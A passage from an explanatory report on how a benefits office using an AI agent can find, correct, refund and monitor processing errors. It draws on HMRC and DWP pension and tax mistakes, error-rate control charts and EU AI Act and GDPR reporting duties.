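The benefits office has an advantage over DWP, because a program can search agent logs for a pattern. For the misread birthdays, the program could list every case where the agent changed a date of birth after reading a handwritten form. Reviewers would compare those dates with the original scans. They should also read a random sample of handwritten cases outside the list, in case the pattern is too narrow.

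The search should go back to when the fault began. If the office installed the scanning software on 1 May, the search can start there, but checking a few dozen cases from April would show whether the software caused the errors. The search should also include everyone who complained and was told that the payment was right. The agent that made the errors should not correct them without an independent check, since it may misread the same scans again.

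An organisation can correct past errors only as far back as it has reliable data. HMRC's look-back covers only the tax years from 2020–21, the earliest for which Marks says the data allow reliable corrections, although the error began ten years earlier. A benefits office that deletes its logs after a year would have the same problem with older errors. Because full logs hold sensitive data, the office might keep only a short record for longer, listing the fields changed, the type of form, and the versions of the model and its instructions.

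### Correcting the copies

A wrong entry can spread to other records. HMRC's incorrect figure passed from its year-end calculations into pre-filled tax returns from 2015–16 and into another kind of tax bill from 2016–17. A wrong date of birth in the benefits office might similarly reach the payment schedule, a letter and another department's files.

The office should correct the source first. If a clerk corrects only the copy in the letter software, the overnight refresh will bring the error back. The change history should keep the old value, so that a later reviewer can see what happened.

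Correcting one benefit can also change how much of another a person is due. DWP found that some underpaid pensioners had been overpaid another benefit as a result, so they had no net loss. The office therefore needs to recalculate all the claimant's benefits.

### Telling people and paying them

A look-back can go badly when it depends on people making claims, as the fault in parents' pension records shows. Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of working years that parents and carers needed for a full pension, but it is missing from some people's records. According to Which?'s *State pension error impacting mothers*, DWP could not identify those people or correct their records automatically, so HMRC wrote to people who might be affected and invited them to apply.

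HMRC sent 370,018 letters. DWP's *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments* (2025) reports that by 31 March 2025 DWP had found 12,379 underpayments and paid £104 million, an average of £8,377 each. That is about one underpayment for every 30 letters. Many recipients thought the letter might be a scam. Others decided they were not eligible and did not use the online tool, according to Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach ‘vast majority’ of mothers*.

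DWP then cut the sum it had set aside for these arrears from £1.2 billion to £29.8 million. It did so mainly because it expected fewer people to apply, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2024-25*, so the smaller figure is a very misleading measure of the error. In October 2026 HMRC was still contacting people, with clearer letters, according to *State Retirement Pensions*, a parliamentary question and answer (Campbell and Bell, 2026).

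By contrast, about 3.2 million people will receive a total of £19.3 million for the tax error, or about £6 each, without making a claim. HMRC has the data to work out what it owes them, while many of the parents, who may be owed thousands of pounds, have to apply.

HMRC had at first invited taxpayers to get in touch. It does not normally repay overpayments below £9.99 automatically, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on State Pensions taxation, dated 1 July 2026* (2026). An error of £2.30 a year falls below that limit, however many people it affects. A benefits office can reasonably ignore an isolated 50p error, but it should waive any such limit when its own fault has caused thousands of small losses.

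The office should pay without waiting for an application whenever its records allow. Its letter should give the old and new amounts, the reason, the payment date and a way to object. Before making the first payment, the office should also decide whether to add interest. DWP paid £0.3 million in interest to pensioners who came forward early, then stopped paying interest when the full look-back began, so people with similar losses received different compensation.

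### Changing the agent, the procedure or the form

The office could prevent more misread birthdays by giving the agent full-size scans, blocking changes to a date that a certificate supports, or printing a separate box for each digit. Telling the agent to be careful would probably help less. In the RITE tests, a prompt to inspect values helped agents notice errors but barely improved their final answers.

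Before using the repaired agent, the office should run it several times on the cases it previously got wrong, since a single correct answer may be luck. The office should also run it on cases it previously got right, in case the repair has broken something.

Reviewers can then read new cases of the affected kind, which takes about 33 hours for 100 cases. If 5% of handwritten cases were wrong before the fix and the fix did nothing, the chance of finding no errors in 100 of them would be 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%. Finding none is therefore strong evidence that the error rate has fallen, though it could still be as high as 3%.

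### Following the error rate

To see whether the agent as a whole is improving, the office needs a series of random samples. A *run chart* plots each month's error rate in order, with a horizontal line at the median. Six points in a row on one side of the line suggest a lasting change, because the chance of this in any given six months is 2 × 0.5^6 ≈ 3%. But two years contain many six-month periods, and the chance of at least one such run is about 29% even if nothing has changed, so a run is only a reason to look for a cause.

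A *control chart* adds limits for the variation that chance would normally produce:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the usual error rate and *n* is the number of cases reviewed each month. With 2,000 random cases and a rate of 1%, the square root is about 0.22%, so the limits are about 0.3% and 1.7%. Reviewers would find 20 wrong cases in a typical month. By chance alone, the count would exceed the upper limit, at 34 or more, in about one month in 400.

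The chart is good at detecting large changes. If the true error rate doubled to 2%, the first month's rate would have about an 85% chance of exceeding the limit. At 1.5%, the chance would be only about 25% each month, so the office would wait four months on average to detect the change, while the agent made about 1,000 extra errors.

Improvements can be harder to see. Suppose the office repairs the fault behind the 200 errors in handwritten cases, which lowers the overall error rate from 1% to 0.6%. The monthly rate would fall below the lower limit in only about one month in 20. The six-point rule would probably reveal the change within half a year, but checking handwritten cases directly is much faster.

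Reviewing 2,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes about 667 hours, more than three times the hours the invented office has. With 200 cases, the upper limit rises to 3.1%, and if the error rate doubled, the measured rate would exceed that limit in only about one month in nine. An office this size should keep separate charts for errors that a program can count in every case, such as unsent letters. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so errors that come in clusters will cause more false alarms.

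### Marking a break in the series

A new model version, a new prompt (the agent's written instructions) or a redesigned form can suddenly change the error rate. The office should draw a vertical line on the chart at the date of the change and calculate a new median and new limits from the months that follow. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, a single average across both periods would describe neither version of the agent. When two changes happen in the same month, the office cannot separate their effects using the chart alone. It can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions on the same cases and sending out only one set of results.

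A chart of error rates should also have a line marking any change in how errors are counted. In 2023-24 DWP replaced "claimant error" underpayments with a new category, "unfulfilled eligibility", and recalculated its 2022-23 results to match. Davies marks the change with a line on a chart of underpayments, which shows the 2022-23 figure as 0.9% of spending under the old method and 1.0% under the new one. The next year's figure was 1.2%, so about a third of the apparent rise from 0.9% to 1.2% came from the new method. The benefits office could make the same comparison by reviewing one month's sample under both its old and new rules.

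The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases. In 2025-26 the overpayment rate for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, fell by 1.2 percentage points. The rate for all benefits fell by only 0.1 points, partly because Universal Credit, which has a high error rate, made up a larger share of spending. In the benefits office, if handwritten forms doubled to 8,000 a month, the overall error rate would rise from 1% to about 1.35% with no change in the agent.

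The reported error rate can also rise only because reviewers have become better at finding errors. If the true rate is 1% and reviewers recognise 60% of errors, they will report a rate of 0.6%. If training raises the share they recognise to 90%, they will report 0.9%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. To check for this, the office can mix some cases from before the training into the reviewers' pile without telling them which they are. If the reviewers find more errors in these cases than were found the first time, detection has improved.

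### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act will require companies that develop high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, an incident is serious if it causes a death, grave harm to someone's health, a breach of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

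A £19 underpayment is none of these, and the definition does not provide for adding small losses together. Even if an AI agent had made HMRC's tax error, £2.30 a year would be hard to describe as serious damage to anyone's property. A breach of fundamental rights would be easier to argue. If an agent's misreadings mostly affected disabled claimants, the pattern might amount to discrimination, but someone would have to find it first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns, yet the duty to report applies only once an incident is already serious.

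The duty has also been postponed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

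The delay formally covers the part of the Act that defines and regulates high-risk systems, while the reporting duty, Article 73, is in a later chapter. But the duty probably can't apply to any system until the definition takes effect, and the law firm Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the high-risk rules. The duty may never apply to some clerical agents, because a system that performs only narrow or administrative tasks can fall outside the high-risk class, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. An agent that only copies addresses might qualify for that exception, but one that recalculates benefits probably would not.

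Data protection law covers some much smaller errors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK equivalent, an office that sends a claimant's income details to a stranger must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The office could therefore have to report the single letter sent to the old address, but it probably wouldn't have to report thousands of wrong rent dates under either law.
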